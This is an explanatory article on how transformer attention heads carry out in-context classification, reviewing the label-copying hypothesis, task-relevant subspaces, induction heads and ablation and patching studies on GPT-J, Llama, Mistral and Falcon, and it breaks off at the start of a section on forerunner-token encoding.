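# Task-relevant subspaces and label copying in transformer in-context learning

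## In-context classification, attention and the label-copying hypothesis

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task specified by examples in its prompt, without any change to the weights set during training. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. If a prompt gives a few inputs with their labels and then one input without a label, the token the model predicts next will often be the right label. This can work even when the labels are nonsense words chosen for that prompt.

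Transformers use attention heads to move information from one position in the text to another. According to the label-copying hypothesis, some of these heads match the unlabelled input with the labelled ones and copy the matching labels to the position where the model predicts its answer. This hypothesis is usually paired with the idea that the matching takes place within a small set of directions in the model's internal state, called a task-relevant subspace, though either could be true without the other.

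### A prompt with arbitrary labels

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) gave GPT2-large the prompt "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", and the model predicted "foo". Number words have the label "foo" and words of feeling have the label "bar", but the prompt doesn't include this rule.

Each word with its label is a demonstration, and "foo" and "bar" are the label tokens. The last word, "one", is the query. The final colon is the query position, where the model predicts the query's label. The colon before each label is a forerunner token, a name that comes from Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. In their symbols, a prompt with k demonstrations is the sequence

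$$x_1\,s_1\,y_1,\;\; x_2\,s_2\,y_2,\;\;\cdots,\;\; x_k\,s_k\,y_k,\;\; x_q\,s_q$$

where x is an input text, s a forerunner token and y a label token. In language models of this type a position can receive information only from itself and from earlier positions. The input $x_1$ therefore cannot carry any trace of its label $y_1$, while the label token can carry a trace of the input. It is the first place in the prompt where the two can meet.

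With the labels "number" and "feeling", a model could recognise the kind of task and then rely on what it learnt about the word "one" in training, without using the pairing of inputs with labels. Following earlier work, Yu and Ananiadou call this task recognition, and they call using the pairing task learning. They also cite a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that replacing the true labels in a prompt with random ones does little harm to performance. This finding poses a problem for the label-copying hypothesis, since a model that copies labels from matching demonstrations should perform worse when those labels are wrong. Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" prevent task recognition, but people seldom write prompts with such labels, and a mechanism that dominates in those prompts may do less when the labels carry meaning.

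### The residual stream and one attention head

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and after the last layer a final matrix converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. MLP layers process each position separately and only attention layers carry information between positions, so whatever the demonstrations contribute to the answer must pass through attention heads. The label-copying hypothesis is a narrower claim about what those heads compare and what information they carry.

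An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Write $z_j$ for the residual-stream vector at position j, D for its number of dimensions, and $z_q$ for the vector at the query position. A head of dimension r has three matrices of size r × D, namely $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and one matrix $W_O$ of size D × r. It computes a query vector $W_Q z_q$ and, for each position j that it can attend to, a key vector $W_K z_j$. (Every position has a query vector in this technical sense, not just the query of the prompt.) The attention score is their dot product, divided by a constant:

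$$\mathrm{score}_j=\frac{(W_Q z_q)^\top (W_K z_j)}{\sqrt r}=\frac{z_q^\top\,W_Q^\top W_K\,z_j}{\sqrt r}$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{\mathrm{score}_j}}{\sum_m e^{\mathrm{score}_m}}$$

The head then takes a weighted sum over positions and adds the result to the residual stream at the query position:

$$o=W_O\sum_j a_j W_V z_j=\sum_j a_j\,(W_O W_V)\,z_j$$

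Elhage and colleagues leave out the divisor $\sqrt r$, which only rescales the scores. Their main observation is that two matrix products with separate roles determine what a head does. The query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which positions the head takes information from. The value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what information it takes and how that information enters the stream at the destination position. They illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which a one-layer model is run once to record its attention weights, then run again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. For the label-copying hypothesis, this means that matching and copying can be studied separately, even within one head.

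### Why a head compares positions inside a subspace

The query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ has D rows and D columns, but its rank is at most r, which is far smaller than D. This is because $W_K$ has only r rows, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor. $W_K$ maps vectors with D dimensions to vectors with r dimensions, so at least D − r independent directions map to zero. If u is any combination of these directions, then $W_K(z_j+u)=W_K z_j$, and adding u to the residual stream at position j does not change the score. The same argument applies to $W_Q$ and the position that receives information. A head therefore compares two positions only through their components in two subspaces of at most r dimensions, one for the position that receives information and one for the positions that supply it.

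Elhage and colleagues put the typical head dimension at 64 or 128, between a tenth and a hundredth of the residual stream's dimension. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, examine how this restriction limits attention. The dot product of two full residual vectors is a natural measure of similarity, but a head cannot compute it if its dimension r is well below the residual dimension D. They trained six-layer transformers with eight heads on in-context linear regression, where the prompt lists points together with the values of an unknown linear function at those points. The transformers solved the task only when the head dimension was close to the dimension of the points. This kind of regression needs every coordinate of the input, but classifying sentences by sentiment plausibly does not, so a head that ignores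 most of the residual stream may still have all the information it needs for that task.

Any attention head of dimension 128 compares positions within 128 dimensions, before training and on every task, so low rank alone is not evidence for a task-relevant subspace. To draw conclusions about in-context learning, researchers have to find a subspace smaller than the head dimension, or show that the directions carry the information the particular task needs.

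### Attention as a vote over labels

Consider a head whose attention at the query position falls on the k label tokens. Suppose also that its value-output matrix turns the residual vector at a label token into a fixed vector $e(y_j)$, which raises the logit of the word $y_j$. The output of the head is then $\sum_j a_j\,e(y_j)$. With two labels, the terms collect into

$$o=A_{\text{foo}}\,e(\text{foo})+A_{\text{bar}}\,e(\text{bar}),\qquad A_{\text{foo}}=\sum_{j:\,y_j=\text{foo}}a_j$$

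and $A_{\text{bar}}$ is the same sum over the demonstrations with the label "bar". Each demonstration casts a vote for its own label, the size of the vote grows with the attention score, and the label with the larger total gets the larger push. The query-key matrix is the measure of similarity in this vote.

Statisticians have used the same formula since 1964 under the name Nadaraya-Watson regression. It predicts a value for a new point by averaging the values of known points, with weights given by a kernel, a function that measures each point's similarity to the new one. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) states the correspondence for standard attention, where the kernel is the exponential of the scaled dot product between query vector and key vector. The textbook version uses a Gaussian kernel, which falls with the squared distance between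 points. The two kernels are related because expanding the squared distance gives the dot product plus two other terms. One depends only on the new point and cancels when the weights are normalised. The other depends on the length of each key vector and cancels too if all key vectors have the same length.

*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out a remaining difference between attention and textbook kernel regression. Textbook kernel regression measures plain distance between inputs without using the labels, whereas attention learns its similarity matrix from the labels. Training can therefore make two inputs count as similar when they call for the same label, however much they differ in other respects.

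### An example with two coordinates

Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates, sentiment (1 for praise, −1 for complaint) and topic (3 for a film, −3 for a restaurant). Demonstration A praises a film, so its vector is (1, 3), and its label is "foo". Demonstration B complains about a restaurant, so its vector is (−1, −3), and its label is "bar". The query praises a restaurant, so its vector is (1, −3). The task is to classify sentiment, so the right answer is "foo".

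| Coordinates in the comparison | Score with A (foo) | Score with B (bar) | Weight on foo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic | −8 | 8 | below 0.000001 |
| Topic only | −9 | 9 | below 0.000001 |
| Sentiment only | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |

The full dot product with A is 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8, and with B it is 8, so nearly all the weight goes to the wrong label. Topic outweighs sentiment because its numbers are larger. (Dividing by $\sqrt 2$ for a two-dimensional head would shrink the scores to about −5.7 and 5.7, but the wrong label would still get nearly all the weight.) A head of dimension one with $W_Q=W_K=(1\;\;0)$ compares only sentiment. Its scores are 1 and −1, and the softmax gives "foo" a weight of $e/(e+e^{-1})=0.88$. Both heads have the sentiment information the task needs, but the one-dimensional head favors the right label because it leaves out topic, which is misleading here.

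The attention weights depend on the scale of the query-key matrix as well as its direction. Multiplying the sentiment matrix by three raises the weight on "foo" to 0.998, while multiplying it by zero gives both labels a weight of one half. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) treats this scale as setting the width of an attention window, which pretraining can adjust to the tasks. A larger scale narrows the window, so the head shifts from averaging over all the labels towards relying on the label of the nearest demonstration.

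The task is still ambiguous, because "foo" could mean praise or film. Adding demonstration C, a complaint about a film with the vector (−1, 3) and the label "bar", leaves sentiment as the only coordinate that fits all the labels. The sentiment scores are 1, −1 and −1, and the weight on "foo" drops from 0.88 to 0.79, although the query and the right answer haven't changed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes this property of kernel regression, in which weight depends on both similarity and the number of similar observations. A model that combines labels this way should lean towards whichever label is more frequent in its prompt.

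The example also shows a gap in the account, which does not explain how the same model can classify by sentiment in one prompt and by topic in another. A head's weight matrices are the same for every prompt, so a head that reads sentiment does so whatever the demonstrations are about. Either different heads must affect the output in the two prompts, or earlier layers must change the information in the directions that a given head reads.

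### Votes from a real model's attention weights

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, tested the vote on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, using SST-2, a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment. Attention from the query position went mostly to the last few tokens of the query and to the very start of the prompt, but a visible share went to the label tokens. For each head, they took the largest attention weight inside each demonstration, averaged the labels using those weights, and chose the label with the most weight. With one head in the middle of the network, this vote agreed with GPT-J's answer on 89.2% of the test items and with the true label on 86.4%. On five other datasets, the best head for each agreed with the model between 63% and 84% of the time.

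Some of that agreement would arise anyway, because the vote and the model are both usually right. GPT-J's own accuracy was 89.6%, and two classifiers with these accuracies and independent errors would agree about 79% of the time. The observed figure is well above that, but it comes from the best of 448 heads, and selecting the best head somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis. More important, Han and colleagues did not intervene in the model, so the head's attention weights could match the answer without the head producing it.

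They also name two facts that kernel regression does not explain. Language models are sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, which kernel regression ignores, and they tolerate random labels better than a vote over labels should. Their paper therefore presents kernel regression as a partial account that has to be combined with what the model already knows.

### Induction heads

The vote requires the vector at a label token to contain information about the demonstration's input. Otherwise the query could match only the word "foo" itself. Elhage and colleagues had described a circuit with this property in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Its second half is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by raising the probability of [B] after a sequence [A][B] … [A].

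The circuit needs two heads in different layers. A head in the first layer attends to the preceding token and writes information about A into the residual stream at the position of B. When A occurs again, a head in the second layer forms its query vector from A. This query matches the key vector at B's position, which contains the information about A that the first head wrote there. The second head therefore attends to B, and its value-output matrix copies B's identity into the residual stream, which raises B's logit. A model with one attention layer cannot do this, because the key at B's position has to contain information that an earlier attention layer moved there. Elhage and colleagues tested their model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the earlier occurrences, even though the sequence had none of the regularities of language.

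Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence. An induction head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They also proposed that large models contain a looser version, which completes [A\*][B\*] … [A] with [B] when A\* and A are merely similar in some space.

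In-context classification needs that looser version. In the prompt "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:" the word "one" has no earlier occurrence for an exact match to find. The final colon has four, each followed by a label. An induction head that matched identical tokens would attend equally to all four labels, and since two are "foo" and two are "bar", the result would be a tie. Exact matching can therefore explain why the model answers with one of the two labels, but not which one. To break the tie, the comparison must pick up something that "one" shares with "eight" and "two" but not with "love", namely its class. In the coordinates of the earlier example, a class match requires agreement only on sentiment rather than on everything, so an induction head that matched by class would be comparing tokens in a task-relevant subspace.

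The evidence from Olsson and colleagues is somewhat more limited. They measured in-context learning as the fall in a model's prediction error from the 50th to the 500th token of a text, which covers much more than labelled examples. They rate their evidence that induction heads account for most of this effect as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. Later work on how these heads arise also uses the word "subspace", but in a different sense. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that the training of a simplified two-layer transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the space of weights, and observe that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. A task-relevant subspace, by contrast, is a set of directions in the residual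 stream of a trained model.

### Four claims to test

In Yu and Ananiadou's account of label copying, the value-output matrix in the important attention heads extracts the label from each label token, and the query-key matrix measures how similar the query position is to each of those tokens. Cho and colleagues propose a three-step account whose last step makes this comparison within a task-relevant subspace. The combined hypothesis makes four claims that experiments can test separately.

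1. The content of each demonstration reaches its label token. For "eight: foo", the residual stream at "foo" must carry something about "eight", and cutting the path that brings it there should reduce accuracy.
2. The model matches the query with that content. Attention from the query position should favour the labels of demonstrations that resemble the query in the respect the task depends on, and it should shift when the content changes.
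3. The match uses few dimensions. A small set of directions, fewer than the head dimension already guarantees, should be enough to decide where attention goes.
4. The identity of the label is what gets copied. What arrives at the query position should be "foo" as a word, so that exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the demonstrations exchanges the answers too.

None of the claims implies the next. A head could match correctly while using nearly all of its 128 dimensions. It could also match using only a few and then carry over something other than the word, such as a direction representing "number" that later layers convert into "foo". And a model could place the content of a demonstration at its label token for some other purpose and never compare it with the query. Evidence for one claim therefore gives limited support to the others, and measuring only the accuracy of the final answer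 cannot distinguish between them.

### Probing, ablation and patching

Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to find out whether they carry a given piece of information. Cho and colleagues, for example, use a centroid classifier, which computes the average activation for each class and assigns a new activation to the nearest average. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which bears on the first claim, but not that the model uses it. In the two-coordinate example, a probe would recover the topic of every input, even though the sentiment head doesn't use topic.

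Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to measure what the model loses. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on synthetic token sequences, setting the output of all induction heads to zero brought language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters down to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but was severely impaired. Removing an equal number of randomly selected other heads did little or no harm, which suggests that the damage wasn't simply due to losing that many heads. However, ablating a whole head removes both its matching and its copying, so this experiment doesn't show which of the two the model needed.

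Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal activation with its value on another prompt and measures the change in output. It can also replace only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace, which makes it the natural test of the third claim. In the example with demonstrations A and B and the query (1, −3), suppose the sentiment head's weights are the model's probabilities. The margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other, is then 2 nats. Replacing the query's sentiment coordinate with the value from a complaint changes the vector to (−1, −3), lowers the weight on "foo" to 0.12, and moves the margin to −2. Replacing the topic coordinate instead leaves the margin at 2. In a real model, researchers don't know in advance which directions represent sentiment or topic, so they have to find them before they can patch them.

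## The first tests: label words and the "foo" and "bar" heads

The first experiments on label copying, from 2023 and 2024, used GPT2-XL, GPT-J and the first Llama, older models with no more than seven billion parameters. Larger and newer models may do the same task with a different mix of heads. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how information from the demonstrations moves through the prompt. Their main model was GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and they repeated several tests on GPT-J. The tasks were to classify sentiment (SST-2), question type (TREC, six classes), news topic (AGNews, four classes) and emotion (EmoContext, four classes). Each prompt had one demonstration per class, with ordinary words such as "Positive" and "Negative" as labels.

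### From the text to the label words, and from there to the answer

A large attention weight doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. Wang and colleagues therefore used a saliency score, which combines the weight with its effect on the loss $\mathcal L$, the model's error on the task. For layer l, let $A_{h,l}(i,j)$ be the weight that head h gives to position j when it computes its output at position i. The score of the link from j to i is

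$$I_l(i,j)=\left|\sum_h A_{h,l}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A_{h,l}(i,j)}\right|$$

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so multiplying the two estimates how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero. With a single head, a weight of 0.2 and a derivative of −3 give a score of 0.6, while a weight of 0.9 and a derivative of zero give a score of zero.

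They averaged this score separately over links from the earlier text to the label words, links from the label words to the query position, and all remaining links. In the shallow layers, near the input, links into the label words scored high and links from the label words to the query position scored low. In the deep layers, links from the label words to the query position scored highest. But these are averages per link, and an SST-2 prompt with two demonstrations has only two links from label words to the query position, against thousands of other links. The result shows that one such link matters more than a typical link elsewhere, but the label words could still supply less than half of what the query position receives.

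Saliency is only an estimate, so Wang and colleagues also blocked attention to test its effect. In the first five layers, they zeroed every attention weight from a label word to earlier positions, so the label word had no access to its own demonstration. This often changed the model's answers. Doing the same in the last five layers made almost no difference, and neither did blocking attention from randomly chosen non-label words. They found a similar pattern with labels unrelated to the task. These results support the first of the four claims, that the content of a demonstration has to reach its label token.

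But the block cuts the label word off from the words that format the prompt, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", as well as from the content. In one AGNews example from Wang and colleagues, the model chose "World" among the four labels both with and without the block. The five most likely next words included "World", "Technology" and "Politics" without the block, and included a line break, "The" and "Google" with it. In this example, the block mainly disrupted the prediction that a label comes next, rather than the choice between labels.

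A compression experiment gives better evidence about what information the hidden states contain. Wang and colleagues computed the hidden states (the residual-stream vectors in every layer) for the label words and formatting tokens, then discarded the rest of the demonstrations. With these stored states, GPT-J gave the same label as with the full prompt on 89% of test items, and its accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. When the prompt contained just the text of those tokens, without the stored states, agreement was 53%, so the states must have held information from the discarded text. Stored states of random non-label words, together with the formatting tokens, gave 49% agreement, and the best of twenty random sets gave 71%. The label words were not enough without the formatting tokens, which include the forerunner tokens whose role later experiments examined.

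For the second half of the path, Wang and colleagues compared attention at the query position with the model's choice of label. In the deep layers, attention to the label words predicted this choice with an AUC-ROC of about 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This is a correlation, and with ordinary label words it could reflect task recognition, in which the model matches the new review to the meaning of a word like "Positive".

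They then used four extra examples per class to learn a factor for each head, layer and class that multiplies the attention to that class's label word. This raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, whereas putting the extra examples into the prompt lowered it to 46.9%. Attention to label words can evidently control the answer. But they trained the factors to improve accuracy, so the gain doesn't show that the unmodified model was using this attention well, or even using it much.

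GPT2-XL did not do the tasks well. It scored 61.3% on SST-2, where guessing gives about 50%, and 15.4% on EmoContext, where guessing uniformly among the four labels would give 25% on average. Most of the tests above measure agreement with the model's own answers, so they show how information reached answers that were often wrong.

A smaller analysis by Wang and colleagues anticipates the idea of a task-relevant subspace. On TREC, they kept only the parts of the label words' key vectors that lie along directions in which the query vectors vary strongly. From the distances between these reduced keys, they identified the pair of classes that GPT2-XL confused most, descriptions and entities. They didn't test how many directions the model needed.

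### Twelve heads and two answers

Yu and Ananiadou looked for the individual heads that carry the label to the query position. Besides the small example in GPT2-large, they studied Llama-7B, with 1,024 heads, and GPT-J. Their five datasets covered financial news, AGNews topics, Amazon reviews, hate speech and SST-2. By using "foo" and "bar" as labels they prevented the direct match between a review and the word "Positive". Every prompt had one of two forms:

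- S0: bar, S1: bar, S2: foo, S3: foo, S4: (the correct answer is "foo")
- S0: foo, S1: foo, S2: bar, S3: bar, S4: (the correct answer is "bar")

S0 and S1 are sentences of one class, and S2, S3 and the query S4 are sentences of the other.

Yu and Ananiadou ranked the heads in two ways. First they set the parameters of each deep-layer head to zero in turn and measured how much accuracy fell. Then they measured how much each head's output raised the log-probability of the predicted label when added to the residual stream at that layer. They calculated probabilities from intermediate vectors by applying the model's final matrix to them. They called heads in the top ten of both rankings "in-context heads". Each model had six that supported "foo" and six that supported "bar". These twelve were about 1% of the heads in Llama and just under 3% in GPT-J. The table gives the percentage accuracy with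 each group of six set to zero.

| Model and correct label | All heads intact | Without the "foo" heads | Without the "bar" heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, "foo" | 86.0 | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Llama-7B, "bar" | 89.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-J, "foo" | 81.4 | 10.6 | 98.9 |
| GPT-J, "bar" | 94.1 | 99.9 | 51.4 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, is the average over the four cases in which the removed heads supported the correct label. In the other four cases, accuracy rose to an average of 99.3%. Without its six "foo" heads, Llama output "bar" almost every time, so its accuracy on an equal mix of the two prompt forms would be about 50%. This is strong evidence that these heads write a particular label into the output, but a head can do this without comparing any sentences. Yu and Ananiadou also don't report a comparison with removing six randomly chosen heads.

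They next examined what the heads copy. A value-output vector is what a head's value-output matrix produces from the residual stream at one position, before the attention weight scales it. In the GPT2-large example, the vectors at "bar" positions corresponded most closely to words like "BAR", "Barron" and "Bars", and the vectors at "foo" positions to "foo", "Foo" and "FO". In the larger models, they measured the log-probability of "foo" minus that of "bar" for each vector. Llama's "foo" heads gave 0.61 at "foo" positions and −0.57 at "bar" positions. These heads can copy either word about equally well, so which label they promote depends on where they attend. GPT-J's "foo" heads gave 0.96 at "foo" positions and 0.10 at "bar" positions, so they push towards "foo" more or less regardless of where they attend. Across the in-context heads, label positions accounted for 99.1% of the total push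 towards one label or the other.

The key vectors looked different. In GPT2-large, the key vector at the "bar" after "love" corresponded to words such as "kisses", "charms" and "happiness", and the one at the "foo" after "two" to words such as "three", "twelve" and "sixteen". These keys contain information about the input before the label, as the second claim requires. Some other lists are much less clear, such as "style", "oriented" and "height" for the key after "like". In an AGNews prompt that Yu and Ananiadou decoded in the same way, the query and a sports demonstration were both about Liverpool, and that name also appeared in the key and query vectors. Matching the name would have given the right answer even if the model had not recognized the topic as sport.

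On this evidence, Yu and Ananiadou describe the query and key matrices as "two towers", a term from search and recommendation systems. In those systems, one encoder, or tower, turns a request into a vector, another does the same for each candidate item, and the dot product of the two vectors measures how well they match. Here one tower would encode the query position and the other would encode each label position, including the information it has gathered from its demonstration. Label copying then amounts to metric learning, or learning a measure of similarity. Yu and Ananiadou point out that the same two matrices would have to provide a suitable measure for every task the head takes part in. They didn't measure how many dimensions the comparison uses, so their results don't bear on the third claim.

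### Similarity or recency

The main evidence for matching came from the attention weights. Yu and Ananiadou compared the two prompt forms, which swap "foo" and "bar" but keep the sentences in place. Each cell in the table below gives the average attention weight when the answer is "foo", followed by the weight when the answer is "bar", which is calculated from the percentage changes they report.

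| Heads | Attention to "foo" positions | Attention to "bar" positions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, "foo" heads | 0.74 → 0.58 | 0.05 → 0.11 |
| Llama-7B, "bar" heads | 0.37 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.37 |
| GPT-J, "foo" heads | 0.54 → 0.31 | 0.04 → 0.12 |
| GPT-J, "bar" heads | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.38 |

In all four groups, attention moved from "foo" to "bar". The content of the value-output vectors changed less and in no consistent direction, so Yu and Ananiadou concluded that attention was the main cause of the change in the answer. Even after the exchange, Llama's "foo" heads attended about five times as much to "foo" as to "bar", so their bias toward "foo" is much stronger than any response to the demonstrations.

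A more serious problem is that, in both prompt forms, the correct label is also the label of the last two demonstrations. A program that ignored the sentences and repeated the most recent label would score 100%. A head that favoured later positions would move its attention from "foo" to "bar" when the labels changed places, just as a head that matched sentences would. The small prompt in GPT2-large has the same flaw, because "eight: foo two: foo" comes directly before "one:". Replacing S4 with a sentence from the class of S0 and S1, while keeping the demonstrations unchanged, would separate the two explanations. Attention should then move to the earlier labels if the head matches sentences, but stay on the later ones if it favours later positions.

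Yu and Ananiadou knew about recency bias and tested it separately. They moved the two "foo" demonstrations to the front without changing the sentences, their labels or the correct answer. Attention to "foo" fell in the "foo" heads, and attention to "bar" rose in the "bar" heads. Order alone can therefore produce the kind of shift they had attributed to similarity.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the demonstrations. The test used four orders, two ending in "foo" and two ending in "bar", with "foo" always correct. A model that matched sentences perfectly would have the same accuracy in all four, for a standard deviation of zero. A model that repeated the last label would score 100% on two and 0% on the others, for a standard deviation of 0.5 (or 0.58 with the sample formula). The reported values ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 across the datasets for Llama and from 0.27 to 0.45 for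 GPT-J. On average, both models were closer to repeating the last label than to perfect matching. A constant preference for "foo" would also lower the standard deviation, so values below 0.5 don't prove that the models did some matching.

Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to two effects of position. Position affects the attention scores inside the in-context heads, and it also affects what the query position absorbs in earlier layers, where nearby demonstrations may contribute more than distant ones. If the vector at the query position already contains information from the last two demonstrations, it will resemble the keys at their labels, so recency can also work through similarity. To reduce the bias, Yu and Ananiadou removed the positional term from the in-context heads and recalculated the heads' outputs. The spread in accuracy fell by 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J, so most of the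 sensitivity to order remained. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, credit them with tracing recency bias to the query-key comparison, and find a set of heads in newer models that works against the latest label.

Majority-label bias is easier to explain, since a vote over labels predicts it. When Yu and Ananiadou removed one of the two "foo" demonstrations, the total weight on "foo" fell and the weight on "bar" rose. To correct the bias, they multiplied the rarer label's weighted value-output vectors by 0.03 times the ratio of the larger count to the smaller, then added the result to the final vector. This reduced the change in accuracy caused by a missing demonstration by 29% in Llama and 15% in GPT-J, although in GPT-J it made the change larger on financial news. The demonstrations in these prompts were in random order, so the effect of label counts doesn't depend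 on the recency confound. However, a model that only counted labels would show the same bias.

These results support the copying half of the hypothesis fairly well. The value-output vectors contain the identity of the label wherever the demonstration appears in the prompt, and removing the heads that write a label removes that label from the answers. In several of the printed examples, the key vectors also contain information about the preceding inputs. However, the shift in attention is not evidence of matching, and the 87.6% accuracy is not evidence that the models had learned the task from the demonstrations.

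### Patching along principal components

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a better prompt design in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*. They worked mainly with Mistral-7B and replaced the sentiment labels of SST-2 with random single digits. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per class, in shuffled order, so the last label was no longer tied to the correct answer.

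Activation patching usually needs a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. Sun and colleagues instead made the counterfactual activation (what the activation might have been on a different prompt) from the original one, a method they call PC patching. It relies on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method has three steps:

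1. Collect the model's activations over many prompts and compute the top three principal components in each layer. Translate each component into words with the model's final matrix, and keep the one that best fits a list of task words such as "negative" and "happy".
2. Shift the original activations along that component. For sentiment, this gives an activation with more or less of the "negative" direction.
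3. Put the shifted activation into one head at a time, keep all other heads at their original values, and record the relative change in the logit of the correct label.

For SST-2 the best fit was in layer 15, where one component corresponded to "negative", "unhappy" and "harsh" even though the labels were digits. Sun and colleagues found no such components when the prompt had no demonstrations. Adding more of the negative component to the residual stream in that layer raised the logit of the negative label and lowered that of the positive one, by about two units over the range they tried. The component therefore has some influence on the answer.

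Sun and colleagues averaged the effect of patching each head over 100 prompts and counted a head as important if patching it lowered the correct logit by more than 1%. Patching the strongest head, in layer 19, lowered it by 6%. They report that 5% of heads were important, which would be about 51 of Mistral's 1,024. This figure is rough, because they also describe the 32 heads in their fine-tuning experiment as 5%, when 32 is 3% of the total. Most of the important heads were in layers 18 and 19. Replacing the important heads' outputs with averages, in order of importance, cut accuracy from 100% to about 24%. Doing the same to random heads, a control that the earlier study lacked, left accuracy above 97%.

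At the query position, the important heads attended mainly to label tokens, and more to those whose demonstrations shared the query's class. To test whether this preference determined the answer, Sun and colleagues swapped the attention scores of the two labels within the heads. After they did this in 20 heads, accuracy was 11%. A model that had only lost the information would still be right about half the time with two labels, so 11% suggests that the model was now giving the opposite label, as label copying predicts. The effect was weaker in other models.

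| Model | Heads changed | Accuracy after exchanging label attention | Accuracy after a random exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 19% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 50% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 41% | 99% |
| Qwen2 72B | 50 | 64% | 98% |

In Qwen2 most answers stayed correct, so other heads, or other routes through the model, must still have pushed it towards the original label. Recency isn't fully ruled out for Mistral either. Its accuracy on SST-2 is between 61% and 80% elsewhere in the paper, so its starting accuracy of 100% here suggests that Sun and colleagues tested only prompts that the model had answered correctly. If Mistral tends to predict the last label, that selection would contain too many prompts where the last label is correct.

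They also repeated the test of whether content must reach the label tokens. Blocking attention from the labels to the inputs, up to layer 17 in Mistral, reduced accuracy to 56%, compared with 97% for a random block. Because the labels were digits, this drop reflects a loss of the ability to learn the task from the prompt, which was harder to establish with "Positive" and "Negative". Accuracy with the same block was higher in Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, at 65% and 67%. Wang and colleagues had treated all earlier text as a source for each label word. Sun and colleagues found that labels in the shallow layers take information mainly from their own demonstration, which is the link a matching head needs.

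The five most important heads in Mistral were mostly the same for sentiment, hate speech, question similarity and subjectivity. But the leading component in layer 15 changed with the task, from "harmful" and "toxic" for hate speech to "opinion" and "criticism" for subjectivity. This suggests that the tasks share heads, and that earlier layers change the information those heads receive.

There is also some evidence on dimension. Sun and colleagues kept only the top ten principal components of the last token's vector in layer 19. Mistral's average accuracy on four tasks with number labels rose from 69.2% to 73.5%, and Llama 3 8B improved by a similar amount. Ten directions were evidently enough for later layers to produce the answer. But some of the important heads have already written to the last token by layer 19, so those directions may carry the copied label rather than the features used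 to find it. Testing the third claim would require restricting what the heads compare, before any label has reached the query position.

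## A three-step account in Llama 3 and Falcon

The "foo" and "bar" experiments identified heads that write a label into the output, but they left open how a model finds the right label. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues propose that it does so in three steps:

1. The model encodes each input text at its forerunner token, such as the colon after "sentiment".
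2. It merges this encoding into the residual stream at the label token that follows.
3. At the query position, attention heads look for label tokens whose merged content resembles the query's encoding. They make this comparison in a task-relevant subspace and copy what they find to the query position.

The second and third steps are the two halves of an induction circuit, except that the label token receives a summary of a whole text instead of the identity of one token.

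Cho and colleagues studied Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon with 7 and 40 billion. Most of their measurements come from Llama 3 70B, because the steps are easier to tell apart in its 80 layers. They used six datasets: SST-2, TREC and AGNews, which also appeared in the earlier experiments, and MR (positive and negative film reviews), Financial Phrasebank (three classes of sentiment) and SST-5 (film reviews on a five-step scale). They tested 512 items from each dataset, normally with four demonstrations per prompt.

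The labels were ordinary words such as "positive" and "sports", so task recognition could contribute to the answers. Four demonstrations cannot include all five labels of SST-5 or all six of TREC, so the correct label is missing from many prompts. This complicates several of the results.

### Encoding a text at its forerunner token

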